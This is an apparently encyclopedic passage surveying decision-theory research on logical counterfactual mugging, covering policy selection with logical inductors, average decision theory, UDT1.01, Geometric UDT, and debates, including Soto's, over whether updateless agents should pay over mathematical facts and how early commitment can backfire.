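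In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could watch for muggings from the start and choose its response as soon as it detected one. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging. Armstrong also suggested committing to ignore the coin. Demski accepted this for the special case, but doubted that all information divides neatly into facts to use and facts to ignore. A policy can handle both kinds because it specifies how to react to each piece of information.

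Richard Ngo suggested applying the same method again. The agent would use the market at f(f(n)) to choose how to use the market at f(n), and use that market to choose how to act on P_n. If f is the base-2 logarithm, then on round one trillion the agent would use a market that had run for about 5 steps to choose how to use one that had run for about 40. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about when an agent should be updateless, because mistakes in either direction could be serious. An AI that updates too much could miss the chance to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does, and one that updates too little could give up control to beings that humans don't believe exist.

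In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski describes how an agent might give up control like this. An updateless agent with a broad prior may keep obeying the commands of imaginary gods because it never stops caring about the possible worlds in which they exist. A reader replied that an ordinary Bayesian can have the same problem, since it might never eat apples if it gives a high prior probability to a god who rewards people after death for avoiding them. The reader asked why a reasonable prior wouldn't solve the problem for both agents. For policy selection, that solution requires finding a stage at which the inductor's prices amount to a reasonable prior, which is the original question about f.

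Martín Soto, who later worked with Demski on a version with several layers, also answered Ngo. Soto agreed that more layers protect better against learning too much, but they also make the earliest layer's decisions sillier and leave open how fast f should grow. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution, because choosing a market late enough to have updated on enough information, but early enough not to have updated on too much, requires already knowing which information to use. Unless one is lucky enough to start with the right prior, working that out takes long thought, which removes the ignorance one wanted to keep.

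abramdemski draws a related conclusion about counterfactuals. Someone who studies a decision problem from outside can put different agents into it and compare the results. An agent inside the problem can't do this, because for it there is only one way things are. Policy selection recovers something like the outside view by going back to a state in which the agent didn't yet know what it would do. Different early states give different views, and Demski sees no reason to call one of them correct, though some fit our intuitions better than others.

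Choosing early may also serve the agent badly if it faces a long series of connected decisions and chooses one policy for all of them. Demski expects that such a policy would rarely have reason to replace itself with another that runs equally fast, since it could use the inductor to predict what the other would do and then do the same. But this doesn't show that the policy will be clever enough to copy better ones. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to restrict its own future choices, but doubted that policy selection would lead to one.

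### Average decision theory

An earlier proposal, average decision theory, gets similar behaviour without an early market. The agent considers a finite set of strategies and a sequence of decision problems. For each strategy, it calculates the average utility it would have earned so far by always using that strategy. It keeps the strategy it used in the last round unless another one's average is higher by more than a fixed margin h. The margin stops it from switching back and forth between nearly equal strategies.

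Suppose Omega repeats the logical mugging on successive digits of pi, about half of which are odd. "Always pay" averages about $4,950 a round, and "never pay" averages $0. The agent therefore pays, even when it has already computed that round's digit. LIDT would consider only the current round, treat the digit as settled, and refuse.

The theory's optimality theorem requires two conditions. Each strategy's average must approach a limit, and two strategies that agree from some round onwards must have the same limit, so that early mistakes don't affect it. Under these conditions, the agent's own average approaches a limit no more than h below that of the best strategy in the set. To see why, note that every strategy's average eventually varies by less than h/2. From then on, no rival can move ahead of the agent's current strategy by more than h, so the agent stops switching. It therefore agrees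 with one strategy from some round onwards and earns the same average in the limit. If the averages are too hard to compute, the agent can use a logical inductor's estimates instead, and the theorem still holds.

Average decision theory assumes that the agent has a trustworthy way to calculate what a strategy would have earned, which is a counterfactual. It therefore solves the choice between 5 and 10 only by assumption. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen describes one way an agent might learn such values. ("Garrabrant inductor" is an older name for a logical inductor.) The method gives every trader a possible action as input and builds a separate set of prices for each action, but it scores the traders only on the action the agent actually took. A trader can therefore make false predictions about actions the agent avoids without losing money, and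 Benson-Tilsen says that the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals.

Whether the agent pays also depends on which problems are on the list. If the list includes only the even digits, Omega asks for money on every round and never gives any. "Always pay" then averages −$100, so the agent refuses, even though its situation when facing any particular even digit is the same as before. The choice of list plays the same role as the choice of prior in updateless decision theory, since it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for. A broader list seems safer, but no rule determines which list is right. The theory also fails when a single early decision has permanent effects, because the agent ignores them.

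Demski considers it an advantage that policy selection takes its uncertainty from the early market and so doesn't depend on an arbitrary list. This advantage is only partial, because policy selection can cope with an unrepresentative list only while the early market hasn't learned the list's pattern. Logical inductors learn patterns across rounds, as the theorem about lists of provable sentences guarantees. If the coin on every round were an even digit, the early market would come to expect an even digit next time, although it couldn't compute the digit. The agent would then expect to lose $100 on every round by paying, so it would refuse.

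### Attempts to do without a fixed f

In 2023, Soto and Demski developed a logical-inductor version of updateless decision theory, with extra conditions on the inductor's beliefs. Demski and colleagues later judged it not very good, and it didn't lead to a proof that such an agent would want to remain as it is. They now hope to find conditions under which an agent uses new information unless it expects to benefit from ignoring it. One condition would require expectations to add up properly even for quantities that the market doesn't yet trade. Another, proposed by Soto, says that an agent that believes a general statement should also believe each of its instances, including those too long for the market to price. They conjecture, but have not proved, that such conditions will be enough.

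*Doubts about Updatelessness* looks for the dividing line in what the predictor does. Suppose the agent may look at an auxiliary bit before a counterfactual mugging. Whether the bit is 0 or 1, the coin matches it with probability 75%. The agent loses $1 by paying when the coin is 0, and gains $2 when the coin is 1 if it would have paid. Always paying is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. An agent that looks at the bit can average $0.625 by paying only when the bit is 1, because a policy of paying is worth $1.25 when the bit is 1 and −$0.25 when it is 0.

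As with the practice tosses, this works only if Omega keeps the auxiliary bit at its actual value when it considers what the agent would have done. The essay generalises this with the standard proof that free information can't lower expected utility, applied to policies instead of actions. An agent should update on everything the predictor will hold fixed before choosing a policy. Unlike f, this rule uses a feature of the problem to decide what the agent should know. But the proof assumes ordinary probabilities, and with a mathematical coin it is often unclear what Omega can hold fixed while changing a digit of pi. The essay grants that policy selection can handle such hard cases, but not in a principled way.

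A revised updateless theory called UDT1.01 picks a different early state of the inductor for each decision. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* first explains the benefit of deciding late. If one of two boxes holds $10 and the agent will soon learn which, choosing now is worth $5 on average and waiting is worth $10. Under some assumptions, logical inductors come to prefer waiting for this reason. The most doubtful assumption is that committing early has no benefit of its own. It fails when an opponent can see an early commitment but can't predict what the agent would do after more thought. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for instance, committing early to one box earns 10 and waiting earns 1.

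UDT1.01 therefore has the agent use its current beliefs to evaluate an action's effects on the future. For effects on a branch of events that didn't happen, such as the one in which Omega's digit was odd, the agent uses the beliefs of its latest past self that didn't yet know which branch would happen. In a logical mugging, that is the self just before it learned the digit. A more recent self would dismiss the question as settled, and an older one would have preferred to wait and commit when it was better informed. The agent can break its past self's commitment if the stakes turn out to be much higher than that self expected.

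This removes the need for one function f that suits every problem. However, inductors often learn a mathematical fact gradually. For example, an agent that has picked up several rules of thumb about whether a number is prime has no obvious last moment of ignorance. UDT1.01 also doesn't yet run on a logical inductor. The essay reports a method for getting sensible beliefs about exponentially many possibilities from an inductor, but says this was not quite enough to combine UDT1.01 with logical inductors.

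A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* would have the agent update on the results of its computations but not on its observations, so it would never use an early state to judge mathematical claims. In counterfactual mugging, this agent would pay if the coin is ordinary and refuse if the coin is a digit it has computed, a loss the commenter accepts. It would also presumably two-box in Agent Simulates Predictor, since it learns the prediction by computing it. The commenter suggests that an agent that expected many logical muggings could commit in advance to paying. Soto answers that it would have to commit before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be a bad one.

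Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) treats the choice of policy as a negotiation between several hypotheses that make up the prior. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of the gains under each hypothesis, compared with what it would do if it updated on everything. In Nesov's problem, suppose the digit is even under one hypothesis and odd under the other. Paying loses $100 under the first hypothesis and gains nothing there, so the agent refuses. If a second Omega offered the opposite deal on the same digit, a policy of paying both would gain $9,900 under each hypothesis, and the agent would pay. A commenter notes that the method does poorly when what is good under one hypothesis is bad under another.

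The way the prior is split now matters as much as f did. If a single hypothesis covers both parities, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 and the agent pays Nesov's Omega after all. In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski says that a single hypothesis gives ordinary updateless decision theory (UDT), while a fine enough division gives an agent that updates on everything. The essay defends updateless reasoning but counts the need for a prior as "a real cost of UDT", because someone has to decide which mathematical truths the prior should already contain. One remedy the essay mentions is to store the prior alongside the agent's current beliefs and let it change over time.

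## Whether an agent should pay over a mathematical fact

Policy selection and most of its successors are meant to produce an agent that pays in a logical counterfactual mugging, but some of the people who work on them doubt that the agent should pay. By the time Omega asks for the $100, the agent has computed the digit and knows it is even. The $10,000 would go to a version of the agent in a world where the digit is odd, and no such world is possible.

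### The case for paying

The main argument for paying is that an agent would not keep a decision theory under which it refuses. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that an agent that has not yet computed the digit should accept an offer today to become one that pays tomorrow, and that ordinary expected-utility theory is enough to show this.

The argument requires the agent to treat an uncomputed digit like an untossed coin. In the discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, one reader supports this by imagining a safe that contains a fact about the world and whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels exactly like not knowing the answer. If the agent should pay when the mugging depends on the contents of the safe, it is hard to see why it should refuse when the mugging depends on the answer.

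Another reader in that discussion thinks the two kinds of ignorance do differ. Updateless decision theory usually assumes an agent with ample computing power and a fixed collection of possible worlds. This agent learns from an observation only where in the collection it is. The collection includes both heads and tails, and a good policy does well across both. By computing a digit, however, the agent can learn that some of the worlds it had been weighing were never in the collection. The reader thinks this breaks the theory's assumptions, and that the answer to this puzzle seems to be not to pay. A reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* has the same intuition, and would pay over any single coin toss but leans towards never paying over a digit of pi, because a universe with a different digit might contradict other things the reader has observed.

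The argument from the earlier offer also shows only what an agent would do with an offer that arrived before it knew the digit, and Nesov's problem rules out any such warning. Defenders can answer that people study decision theory to settle in advance how an agent should act, so whoever writes the program is always in that earlier position. This is a good reason for a designer to build an agent that pays, but it gives an agent that already knows the digit no new reason to pay.

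In the philosophical theory of sophisticated choice, an agent predicts what it will later want and plans around that. It expects to refuse Omega and then does, so it never departs from its plan. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that the agent is therefore consistent over time by the usual definition. Another replies that the agent still doesn't endorse itself, because before the toss it would rewrite itself to pay if it could. Soto, who wrote the post, calls a theory stable if an agent following it always acts as it would if it could commit itself in advance. The first commenter finds this definition a bit question-begging and asks whether instability in that sense is a fault.

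Even an updateless agent may have reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues proved that an agent with a fixed prior has no such reason if utility depends only on outward behaviour. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubts that an early decision and a late one are interchangeable in this way. Suppose a person decides whether to program an AI to take some action, or the AI itself decides 1,000 years later, using a computer the size of Jupiter. The person's choice probably correlates with those of other humans and other evolved species, and the AI's with those of other superintelligences. The person may not want the AI to act on correlations that the person can't control. Demski replies that such results always need assumptions, and regards the difference as one of "rituals of cognition", not of policy.

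Some of the disagreement may be about what the question means. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes Paul Christiano, who thinks that much of the disagreement between academic decision theorists and writers on the forum LessWrong is semantic, because they differ over what decision theory is for and what a word like "right" means. If so, one can consistently hold both that a designer should build an agent that pays and that the agent, once asked to pay, would do better to refuse.

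### Who gains from an updateless choice

*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases that earlier discussions had treated as one. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that chooses from an early standpoint gets 10, while LIDT gets 1. The agent that makes the choice receives the extra 9 in the situation it is actually in, and Demski calls this all-upside updatelessness. In counterfactual mugging, which Demski calls mixed-upside, the agent that pays loses $100, and the gain goes to a possible self whose situation the agent no longer believes is real.

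A commenter thinks the gains go to a different possible self in both Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. An agent that has calculated that the opaque box is empty can't fill it by one-boxing. It can only make its own situation impossible, because the predictor would have foreseen the one-boxing and filled the box. In counterfactual mugging, the agent exists whether it pays or not. Demski accepts this and restates the distinction: an all-upside choice rules out some possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while a mixed-upside choice is a gamble on which worlds are real.

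Logical inductors have more trouble with the gamble than with Agent Simulates Predictor. There, one-boxing is the better policy however the agent's probabilities shift, so the agent only has to recognise that. In the gamble with Nesov's stakes, paying is the better policy only if the chance of an odd digit is above 1 in 101, and someone has to decide which state of knowledge that chance should come from. For an ordinary coin, the natural choice is the state just before the toss.

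With a mathematical coin, the agent could decide whether to pay from many different states of knowledge. In Demski's example of a large pseudorandom number that might be prime, paying becomes worthwhile for a number near 10^100 once the agent has ruled out 2 and 3 as factors. Ruling out 5 would raise the chance that the number is prime to about 1 in 61, and ruling out 7 would then raise it to about 1 in 53. Paying looks better after each check, and Demski sees no line between being too updateless and not updateless enough. The agent should be ignorant enough to give Omega the money, but know enough about the structure of the problem to avoid acting randomly.

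One commenter doubts that policy selection is as messy as Demski makes it sound, since it follows from Leonard Savage's theorem on rational choice. The theorem covers "acts", which are functions from things the agent doesn't control to things it cares about. A policy is such a function, so an agent that meets Savage's conditions will behave as if it were picking the policy with the highest expected value. Demski replies that the theorem doesn't determine how much the agent should think before picking.

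Demski suggested using two mechanisms, one that handles all-upside cases perfectly and another that gives a weaker guarantee for the rest. An earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, had achieved the first but not the second. Demski later told a reader that the distinction still seemed useful but had produced no significant results, and that he did not know how to make "updatelessness without uncertainty" fit well with logical induction.

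### Too weak to know that the coin is hard

In the proof-search model from the comments on the same post, the agent searches short proofs, Omega searches medium ones, and only a long proof can settle the coin. The coin is a mathematical statement. If it is true, Omega asks for $100. If it is false, Omega hands over $10,000 provided it can prove that the agent pays if the coin is true. The agent adds up what it can prove each answer would bring for the two values of the coin, and gives the answer with the higher total. It pays for these reasons:

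1. Proofs of medium length are enough to simulate the whole agent, and a short proof shows this. So the agent can find a short proof that paying brings −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, a total of $9,900.
2. To refuse, it would have to find a proof that refusing brings more. That would require Omega to reward a refuser, so there would have to be a medium proof that the agent pays if the coin is true.
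3. If the agent refuses, there is also a medium proof that it refuses. Together the two proofs show that the coin is false, and their combined length is still medium.
4. By assumption, no medium proof settles the coin. So the agent pays.

The last step uses a fact the agent doesn't have. To prove that no medium proof settles the coin, it would have to prove that medium proofs never lead to a contradiction, since a contradiction would prove everything. Short proofs can't establish that. So an agent too weak to compute the coin can't prove that the coin is hard either. The commenter who built the model expected logical inductors to have the same difficulty.

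Demski's answer was that an inductor can instead guess this from experience or from cryptographic assumptions. If the situation prevents even a guess, the agent is right to give some probability to Omega's working out the coin. That probability can be very high before it changes the decision. Let e be the chance that Omega can settle the coin with medium proofs, in which case it rewards every agent when the coin is false. Compared with refusing, a policy of paying is then worth

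½ × [(1 − e) × $10,000 − $100],

which is positive as long as e is below 99%.

The commenter thought updatelessness would be easy to program if the inductor could recognise hard coins. The agent would spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program, then run it. If the agent faces a plain bet on the coin, the best successor computes the coin before betting. If it faces Omega, the best successor pays. Demski pointed out that this has the same difficulty as choosing f in policy selection. Even if the inductor can tell which coins are hard, there is no principled way to decide when the agent should choose.

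### How Omega imagines a different digit

Nesov's Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were different, which may have no definite answer if the agent computes the digit for itself. In the discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, one reader proposed that Omega compare proofs. When the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay" are both true, because their shared premise is false. Omega could go by whichever statement has the shorter proof, which is the first one if the agent is plainly programmed to pay. A critic asked why an agent should lose the prize just because the digit has a very short proof, which would make both statements easy to prove. The proposer replied that a logical coin may have to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. Eisenstat's counterexample, which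 led to Troll Bridge, is another reason for caution, because it shows that a short proof may not reflect what an action would cause.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which sets out the MUPI framework, describes the idea of a deterministic algorithm giving a different output as not yet mathematically well defined. Under MUPI, the agent doesn't have to imagine a mathematical fact being different from what it is, but Nesov's Omega still does.

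*Doubts about Updatelessness* shows what can go wrong when Omega does this to an inductor. In its example, the inductor is advanced enough to know the digit beforehand, and its policy is to pay only when it believes that Omega won't ask. Suppose the digit is really 1, the case where Omega gives out money. Omega simulates the agent in a world where the digit is 0 by altering every calculation of the digit that it can find among the inductor's traders. In inductor A, most of the wealth belongs to traders that compute the digit in a disguised way, so Omega misses them. The altered A still believes that the digit is 1, so it would pay if asked. In inductor B, the rich traders compute the digit openly, so the altered B believes that the digit is 0 and would refuse. Omega rewards A and not B, although the two have the same beliefs and policy in the real world.

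The essay concludes that the problem is unfair because the reward depends on how the agent thinks rather than on what it does. Demski's definition of fairness also excludes such problems. The essay suggests that being updateless about mathematics is about controlling the computation the predictor runs, rather than caring what happens in impossible worlds. An agent that knew how Omega would alter it could rewrite itself to pay exactly when its beliefs showed signs of that alteration, but this helps only if Omega simulates the rewritten agent.

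In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski suggests that a case should count against a decision theory if the agent regrets decisions that result from belief changes it could foresee in normal operation. So if Omega copies the agent and shows the copy evidence that the agent might really have seen, the agent should be prepared for that. If Omega gives the copy an entirely different prior, the agent can't be expected to do well. A digit of pi doesn't fit clearly into either category. The agent could foresee learning that the digit is even, but once the digit turns out to be odd, Omega can make the copy believe it is even only by tampering.

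In the essay's example of an auxiliary bit that matches the coin 75% of the time, the best policy depends on what Omega holds fixed. Paying only when the bit is 1 averaged $0.625, compared with $0.50 for always paying, but only because Omega left the bit unchanged when it imagined a coin of 0. If Omega also sets the imagined bit to 0, an agent that pays only when the bit is 1 never wins the $2. It still loses $1 on the one round in eight when the bit is 1 and the coin is 0, so it averages −$0.125. The best policy is then to pay only when the bit is 0, which averages $0.625. Omega can announce which method it uses for an ordinary bit, but for a digit of pi it would have to specify how much other mathematics changes along with the digit.

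One of two readers who replied to the essay objected that an inductor can't predict a digit too distant to compute efficiently, and that logical counterfactual mugging is meant to be about questions the agent can't answer in advance. This is right about an inductor that has run for a limited time, but the essay is about one that has already learned the digit. The objection therefore narrows the essay's conclusion without refuting it.

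The other reader constructed a mugging in which Omega doesn't have to assume anything false about mathematics. At first, nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about the parity of some digit, and later everybody does. While still ignorant, Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will later pay $1, given that the digit is odd. This is an ordinary conditional probability, because both parities are still open. Once everyone can compute the digit, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability p if it is even, and the agent may pay Omega $1 if it is odd. An agent that predictably pays can expect ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50, and one that predictably refuses gets nothing.

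LIDT would refuse to pay here too, but the example shows that a logical mugging can be well defined if the prediction comes before anyone knows the digit. Nesov's Omega knows the digit when it predicts, so the tampering objection still applies to the original problem.

Whether the agent should pay also depends on how Omega chose the mathematical fact. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* imagines Omega offering $100 if the second prime number had been 4, and asking for $1 because it is 3. The commenter first suggested that the agent should judge the deal by modelling how Omega picked the statement. Demski objected that relying on Omega's view of the odds would commit the agent to bad deals, such as giving up $10 to gain $1 million in an incredibly unlikely world. The commenter agreed but said that an agent should also refuse an Omega that searches for complicated false statements,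 even if the agent can't tell that they are false. Demski added that the answer may depend on whether the agent already knows which mugging it faces. If Omega is as likely to pick a true statement as a false one, paying even over an outright contradiction could be part of a policy that does well on average.

### The cost of committing before thinking

Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, published in February 2024, responds to the common claim that superintelligent AIs will avoid conflict with one another by being updateless. Soto argues that updatelessness gives up some of the benefit of learning for a strategic advantage, and that this trade can go badly. The main example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does can always avoid a crash, but a rival who knows this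 will go straight and win. So each driver has a reason to commit to going straight before learning anything about the other.

Suppose that winning is worth 10, swerving alone 0, both swerving 5 to each driver, and a crash −100 to each. A driver who is 97% sure that the other will swerve expects 6.7 from committing to go straight and 4.85 from swerving. Two drivers who both start with that belief will both commit and crash. Either could have avoided the crash by thinking longer about the other, but might then have learned that the other had already committed, which would have been a reason to swerve. Working out what another program will do is a mathematical calculation, so the same considerations apply as to Omega's digit.

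Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a rational agent should never be afraid of information. For an updateless agent, learning just means reacting to news as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn whatever it likes. The difficulty is deciding beforehand which information its actions should depend on. No rule settles this independently of the agent's beliefs, and agents with different early beliefs may make conflicting choices. Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem, because an opponent's intelligence may grow too. For example, improving a Go program makes it more likely to beat a fixed human player but not a copy of itself.

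This worry partly motivates the proposal that an agent should update on its computations but not on its observations. Its proponent, commenting on Soto's post, argues that the rule never discourages clear thinking, so races to commit end reasonably. It also preserves cooperation in the Newcomblike problems common in the real world. The proponent expects logical muggings to be rare, and thinks ignoring known mathematics is much worse than losing money in them.

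The first of Soto's two objections is that there may be no sharp line between the two kinds of information, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued about truths of meaning and truths of fact. The proponent answers that the line is clear once the agent has a prior over universes and a channel for observations. Another reader draws the line by what an agent with unlimited computing power could work out without looking at the world. Such an agent could settle every question of computation, but it would still learn from observation.

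The line is harder to apply to a logical inductor, because its deductive process takes in both theorems and observations. Nesov's Omega announces the digit, which counts as an observation. An agent that ignored the announcement would pay, but if it then computed the digit to check that Omega was right, it would refuse.

Soto's second objection is that other agents may not follow the rule. If everyone updated on computations, nobody would gain by committing before thinking, but an agent that committed early anyway might exploit the rest. The proponent asked for a realistic bargaining case in which being updateless about logic helps, since Soto's examples seemed to show it leading to terrible decisions. Soto put off answering. The rule therefore has a known disadvantage in logical muggings, but it is unclear whether it has one in bargaining.

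A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a post from March 2026, offers only a sketch of how to combine updateless policy selection with updating on logic. According to the commenter, the versions of a single agent at different times and in different possible situations are already largely coordinated, and updateless policy selection is the best way to exploit that. But it can't establish coordination between agents that have never considered one another. The commenter suggests that these agents sign a contract, meaning a computation that each allows to influence its policy. Signing can be a step of updating on logic, because the agent starts to take account of a computation it had previously ignored. The contract can then choose updatelessly for every agent that signed it.

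*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* rejects updatelessness about mathematics because an agent might follow a stupid strategy forever after being wrong once about a theorem. It proposes that the agent use everything it currently knows, including mathematics, to choose commitments for the future. Such an agent would pay in muggings it had anticipated before learning the digit, and would have no reason to pay in others. The essay acknowledges that this isn't a clean theory. If the agent can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, it may commit itself while it knows almost nothing, though it might have to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to.
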